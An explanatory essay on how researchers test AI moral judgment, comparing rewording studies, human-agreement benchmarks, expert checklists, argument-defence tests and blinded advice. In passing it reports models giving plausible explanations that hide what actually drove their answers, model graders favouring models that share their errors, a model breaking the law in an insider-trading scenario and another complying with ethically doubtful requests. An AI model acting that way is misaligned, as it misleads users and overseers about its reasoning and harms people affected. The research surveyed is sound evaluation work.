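Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague's drinking can follow its advice and still not learn whether it was right, whereas a chess player can check an engine's advice by playing the move and seeing who wins. Researchers have nevertheless tested AI moral judgment with most of the methods used on judges and critics, partly because so many people already ask chatbots for moral advice.

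They often want to know more than whether the advice is good. In a paper published in Nature in early 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguished *moral performance* (giving morally acceptable answers) from *moral competence* (giving them because of the considerations that matter morally). Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he may lie to his wife about his plans for Friday, and it says no. That is a good answer if he is having an affair, but if the model responded only to the words "lie" and "wife", it will also say no when he is planning her surprise party. UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed the philosopher and co-author Joshua May, uses the surprise party example and adds that deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday, so a competent model would change its answer for the party but not for the day of the week.

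*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains what Haas and her colleagues call the *facsimile problem*, the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from a good imitation. The problem is serious because models have been trained on the standard test questions and the commentary on them. May told UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current systems are morally competent. But his main argument, that existing tests can't establish competence, supports only the weaker conclusion that we don't know whether they are.

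### Asking the same question again

AI models are easier to test by repetition than people are, because a researcher can give a model the same dilemma a hundred times without any memory carrying over.

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) did this with nine models in three invented jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid that without a manager's approval. In another, it works in technical support and has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already said she can't afford one. In the third, a customer asks a financial company what it does with his data, and the model's instructions are to send him a link instead of answering.

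Libert and colleagues wrote each scenario in five different wordings and at five levels of stakes, and ran each combination 100 times. They also wrote versions in which everyone affected wanted the same thing and the rules allowed it. They gave each model a score for each scenario:

C = (S · M · D · P)^(1/4)

- S is *stability*, which falls if the wording changes the verdict.
- M is *monotonicity*, which falls if the model goes back and forth as the stakes rise.
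- D is *decisiveness*, the average of 1 − 4p(1 − p) over the levels of stakes, where p is the share of runs in which the model acted. It is 1 if the model always does the same thing and 0 if it might as well toss a coin.
- P is 2c − 1, where c is the share of correct choices in the versions with an uncontroversial answer. (A negative P counts as 0.)

No model averaged more than 0.75. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often they acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one case. The largest difference was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, between two wordings at the same level of stakes. GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade less often as its price rose, then more often again when the price reached half of the customer's monthly pension. Such reversals were unusual, and monotonicity scores were at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 pairings of model and scenario.

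These results are good evidence that a single test of a model's moral judgment is unreliable. Libert and colleagues go further and suggest that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to such agents. The study used three scenarios, which is not many for so broad a conclusion, and had no human participants. Hodgson's wine judges contradicted themselves within a single flight, so a human help-desk worker might have been erratic too.

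As with the wine judges, passing the test proves little. In the data scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the customer's question nearly every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed its instructions and withheld the answer 85 to 90 percent of the time. Their scores were almost the same, 0.81 and 0.80. Libert and colleagues intended this because they wanted a test they could score without deciding which choice is right.

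The method also needs rewordings that change nothing of moral importance, and someone has to use moral judgment to decide which ones qualify. Changing a comma is safe, but rewriting the whole scenario might make the elderly customer seem more vulnerable. Adding irrelevant details avoids some of this difficulty. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites research in which incidental emotional details shifted models' verdicts by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases.

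Defining what counts as the same judge is also harder with AI systems. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's output is. In an older scenario about insider trading, Libert and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3 percent of runs at the lowest temperature and 53.3 percent at a moderate one. A hospital that wants a reliable adviser would have to test the exact version, instructions and settings it plans to use.

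Researchers can also look for inconsistencies between verdicts. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models' rankings are *transitive*. For example, a model that ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above mercy should also rank honesty above mercy. According to the newsletter of MINT Lab (2026), a philosophy research group, Haas and her colleagues propose checking whether a model keeps its answer when the user pushes back. A good judge should be moved by a new reason, but not by mere repetition of an objection.

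### Matching people's verdicts

Most moral tests of AI count how often a model's answers match people's. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this measures how well a model reproduces a population's judgments, not whether it applies a moral principle correctly. A model can do either without the other, just as a lawyer can predict a court's rulings without knowing how it should rule.

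*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that reach the same verdicts as people also share their reasons. Three people judged each of 500 short moral cases and gave their reasons, and seven models did the same. The three strongest models matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of the cases.

The models' grounds often differed from people's. In one case, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. The people and the models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the toll, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. In cases about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38 percent), while the strongest models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 percent). The models also mentioned promise-keeping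 much less than people did.

This difference matters if the model has to judge a new case, because a model that reacts to the theft might reject a good excuse from a car thief. But people didn't share one another's reasons much either. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both judges chose by the number that at least one of them chose. On everyday wrongdoing, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. On excuses, the averages were 0.27 and 0.24. So the models' habits differ from people's in a consistent direction, but a typical person's reasons are only slightly closer to another person's than to a model's.

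Treating the majority's answer as correct also discards the minority's view. In "Beyond Human Judgment" (2025), Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska avoided this by modeling how annotators disagree, much as Dawid and Skene did for anesthetists. They used more than 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people, who marked which moral concerns, such as care or fairness, appeared in a text. The AI models they tested typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators and missed far fewer moral concerns than people did.

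That result is impressive, but the task is narrower than moral judgment. Someone can notice that a speech appeals to fairness without knowing whether the policy it defends is fair. The estimated labels also come from the annotators, so if nearly all of them overlook something, a model that notices it will appear wrong.

Agreement with people is therefore reasonable evidence on everyday questions, where we have good reason to think most people judge well. It is weaker evidence where cultures differ. All three of Machidon and colleagues' annotators thought that a man who sold a customer a nice truck deserved the customer's recommendation, but the strongest models disagreed. The annotators had a broadly Central European background, and people elsewhere might side with the models. Haas and her colleagues suggest that different cultures may need separate evaluations. Those would show whether a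 model fits each culture, but not what it should do when two cultures conflict.

### When several models agree

When five models are asked the same question, the answer most of them give may still be wrong. Machidon and colleagues found that the strongest models agreed with one another on 91 percent of verdicts, slightly more than people did (88 percent).

The reasoning behind Condorcet's theorem implies that such agreement is useful only if the models make different mistakes, and on questions with known answers they often make the same ones. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would do so 33 percent of the time. Some of the excess may come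 from wrong answers that would tempt anybody, but more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

Training is a likely cause. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, adjust them using similar human ratings, and sometimes train one model on another's output. If a mistaken belief is common in that text, five models may all repeat it, even if a researcher asks them in separate conversations. Ann, Ben and Cara could share an error in the same way because they trained at one school.

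Models also resemble one another on questions with no answer key. In "Artificial Hivemind" (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". The models' moral opinions are probably not much more independent of one another than their metaphors, though nobody can count the moral errors they share without knowing which opinions are wrong.

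Models disagree when companies train them to behave differently. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 dilemmas in which users often ask for something ethically doubtful. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24 percent of requests that would break a moral duty, while Grok 4.2 did almost anything users asked. Such disagreement doesn't make a panel of models more trustworthy, because a vote between Claude and Grok partly reflects their companies' policies. Anthropic's published guidelines, for example, tell Claude to be much more honest than people usually expect of one another.

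Shared errors also affect studies that use models as graders. In Philosophy Bench, three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, scored the answers by majority vote. In the 2025 paper "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight", Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that model graders give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

### Advice without a name on it

Researchers can easily hide whether moral advice comes from a person or a machine. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. About 900 Americans rated the advice, and on average they found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Scientific American's headline, "AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist," is well worded,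 because the study measured how the advice seemed to readers.

In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults similarly rated an AI's explanations of why certain acts are wrong above those written by people. Neither result is explained by readers being impressed by the source.

The main objection is that readers may reward good writing. GPT-4o writes clear, considerate prose on any subject, and a reader who can't tell which advice is right may judge it by the prose. Goldman gave a similar warning about well-coached witnesses. *A moral Turing test*, another study of blinded moral justifications, supports the objection, since it found that people's agreement depended partly on features such as length, typos and words like "lives" and "save".

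The same study found that people were less likely to agree with judgments they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had written them. This may reflect prejudice against AI, but the participants were guessing the source, so the result has the same weakness as Ashton's test of New Jersey wines. They guessed correctly more often than chance, though less than 75 percent of the time, so the blinding was imperfect.

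Dillion's design could test the objection about fluency by adding cases in which one answer is plainly bad. An editor could rewrite the bad answer in GPT-4o's polished style and the good one in clumsy prose. If readers still preferred the good advice, their ratings in harder cases would deserve more trust.

### Experts who score the reasons

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scores models on whether they identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach a coherent judgment and notice when they need more information. On familiar examples from ethics papers, the models generally did better than people without training in philosophy. In new stories where the important facts were mixed in with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. The writer of a textbook dilemma has already picked out the relevant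 facts, so a model that does well on such dilemmas may still fail when a user tells a long, rambling story.

*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) is a larger test, of the same kind, of how models reason about moral problems. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, experts wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis should cover. An automated grader marks which points a model's answer includes. The best models covered only about 70 percent.

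Zhu and Lazar think this low score mostly reflects flaws in the test. No sensible adviser lists every consideration, so they asked models to write a checklist, as the experts had. On 100 of the dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's checklists included 89 percent of the experts' items, compared with 71 percent for its ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the experts' items broke MoReBench's own requirement that items be general enough. Rewriting those items raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

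Zhu and Lazar are surely right that the original scores understated what the models know. It is less clear that checklists measure good judgment, because recognizing that a promise, a friendship and a risk of harm are all at stake is easier than deciding which should take priority. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, scored 81 percent on the checklist task, not far behind Opus, but its ordinary answers scored 54 percent, far below Opus's. Small models may know nearly as much about ethics as large ones, as Zhu and Lazar conclude, or any long list may include most of the points.

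Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' checklists contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts'. GPT-5.4 helped identify which points were unique, and its own checklists had the highest ratio, with 4.4 unique points for each one found only in the experts' list. Given Goel's findings, a different grader should check whether GPT-5.4's checklists were the best.

Even a perfect grader would be comparing the models with a particular group of experts. This comparison works well for finding omissions, since any reader told that an answer left out the children can check whether it did. How a model weighs the considerations is harder to grade, since Singer and Korsgaard might agree on the whole checklist and still reach opposite verdicts.

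### Holding up under questioning

Some researchers have therefore stopped comparing models with a human answer key. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue for testing whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent. Libert and colleagues' stability test is one way to do without a key. In a companion study by the same three researchers, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, the models had to defend their verdicts. The procedure has four steps:

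1. A model reads a difficult dilemma and gives a verdict with reasons.
2. A second model identifies the type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to a rule, and asks the standard critical questions about it. For an appeal to consequences, one question might be how likely those consequences are.
3. The first model answers.
4. Two grader models decide whether its claims are reasonable to believe, bear on the conclusion and give enough support for it.

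Most of the nine models did well on 200 dilemmas. The graders found a failure in only 1 percent of GPT-5.4's defenses, but in 55 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 51 percent of Llama 3.3's. Claude lost marks mainly for qualifying its original claims when questioned, and it rarely contradicted itself.

This may be a virtue. If a doctor recommends surgery and admits under questioning that she would advise against it for an older patient, her advice has become more precise. An adviser who retreats from every claim is useless, but Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring doesn't distinguish justified qualifications from unjustified ones. Claude's low score therefore isn't good evidence of poor moral judgment.

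The two companion studies also rank the models very differently. GPT-5.4 had the fewest failures in defending its verdicts but the lowest average for keeping them stable. The studies used different dilemmas, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a model can evidently argue well for its verdicts even when they are unstable.

To support their grading, Henselmans and colleagues report that the two grader models agreed 89.6 percent of the time on whether a defense had failed. Since only about 18 percent of defenses failed, graders who marked at random at that rate would agree about 70 percent of the time, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.65. This is far better agreement than journal reviewers reach, but the graders may share errors. The method also still depends on somebody's moral judgment, because the graders have to decide which moral claims are reasonable to believe. A consistent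 and articulate defense of slavery would fail only if they rejected its premises.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Scoring a model's reasons measures its competence only if those reasons produced the verdict. Sympathy for the defendant seems to have swayed federal judges in the war crimes experiment, but they never mentioned it. Models can also leave out what influenced their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

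Henselmans and colleagues compared the reasoning that models wrote before reaching a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. For every model they could examine, the main type of argument changed in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Appeals to consequences rose from about 8 percent in the reasoning to 16 percent in the justifications, so a reader who saw only the justifications would overestimate how much the models' reasoning relied on consequences. Some of the changes may be noise, because a single model classified all the arguments and many texts contain more than one type. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison for GPT-5.4, because its reasoning is encrypted.

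Even a model's private reasoning may not have settled its verdict. Researchers can get better evidence by changing the facts of the case. If a model's stated reason for judging an act wrong is that it breaks a promise, they can remove the promise and leave everything else the same. If the verdict doesn't change, the promise probably wasn't decisive, unless another reason was enough by itself.

The closest equivalent to a laboratory test on a painting would be to examine the model's internal calculations. Henselmans and colleagues note that researchers can trace some causes inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict is based on morally relevant considerations.

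### Later opinion and the lack of a winner

Nobody seems to have graded an AI model by whether later generations came to share its moral views. The delay alone makes this impractical. *Brown* came 58 years after Harlan's dissent in *Plessy*, while companies usually replace a model within a year or two.

Researchers can't test a current model's foresight on past controversies either, because the model has read how they ended. Its condemnation of segregation, for example, isn't evidence of foresight. Researchers could instead train a model only on texts written before 1800 and ask it about slavery. If it condemned slavery more firmly than most of the texts it was trained on, that would be some evidence of good judgment for those of us who are sure that slavery is wrong. It would be much weaker evidence of good judgment on questions we are still unsure about.

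For questions that are still open, the greater difficulty is that AI systems influence the opinion that would vindicate them. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both sides on different occasions, and each argument moved readers toward its conclusion, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most of them underestimated the effect. If millions of people consult a few models about eating meat and public opinion then moves toward the models' view, we can't treat the change as independent confirmation. Developers also train new models on published text that people wrote with a chatbot's help.

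Sealing a record of one model's verdicts for thirty years, as private as Pepys's diary, wouldn't keep such verdicts from influencing the public. Other models with much the same training would be giving people much the same verdicts during that time.

Results are quicker to collect, but there is no agreed equivalent of winning. After a chemical leak, we can find out whether the waste reached the nearby school. That matters a great deal, but it doesn't settle whether the model should have waited for the manager. If a hospital used a model to allocate transplant organs, doctors could count how many patients survived and still disagree about whether a young patient should have gone ahead of one who had waited longer. User satisfaction isn't an adequate measure either, because people tend to be satisfied with advice that tells them they were right.

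### The methods side by side

| Method | What it could show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating and rewording a dilemma | That a model's verdicts depend on irrelevant details | A steady model may be steadily wrong |
| Matching people's verdicts | That a model judges everyday cases as most people do | The majority may be wrong, and cultures differ |
| Agreement among models | Little, unless the models' training differs | Models share data and errors |
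| Hiding the source of advice | Whether readers prefer AI advice for itself or for its label | Readers may reward fluent writing |
| Expert checklists | Which considerations a model overlooks | Experts disagree about how to weigh them |
| Critical questioning | That a defense contradicts itself or has gaps | A clever defense may be unrelated to the real reasons |
| Changing the stated reason | Whether that reason affects the verdict | Someone must still decide whether it is a good reason |
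| Later opinion | Foresight, if the model had no influence | The wait is long, and models shape opinion |
| Results | Whether a model predicted consequences correctly | People disagree about which results matter most |
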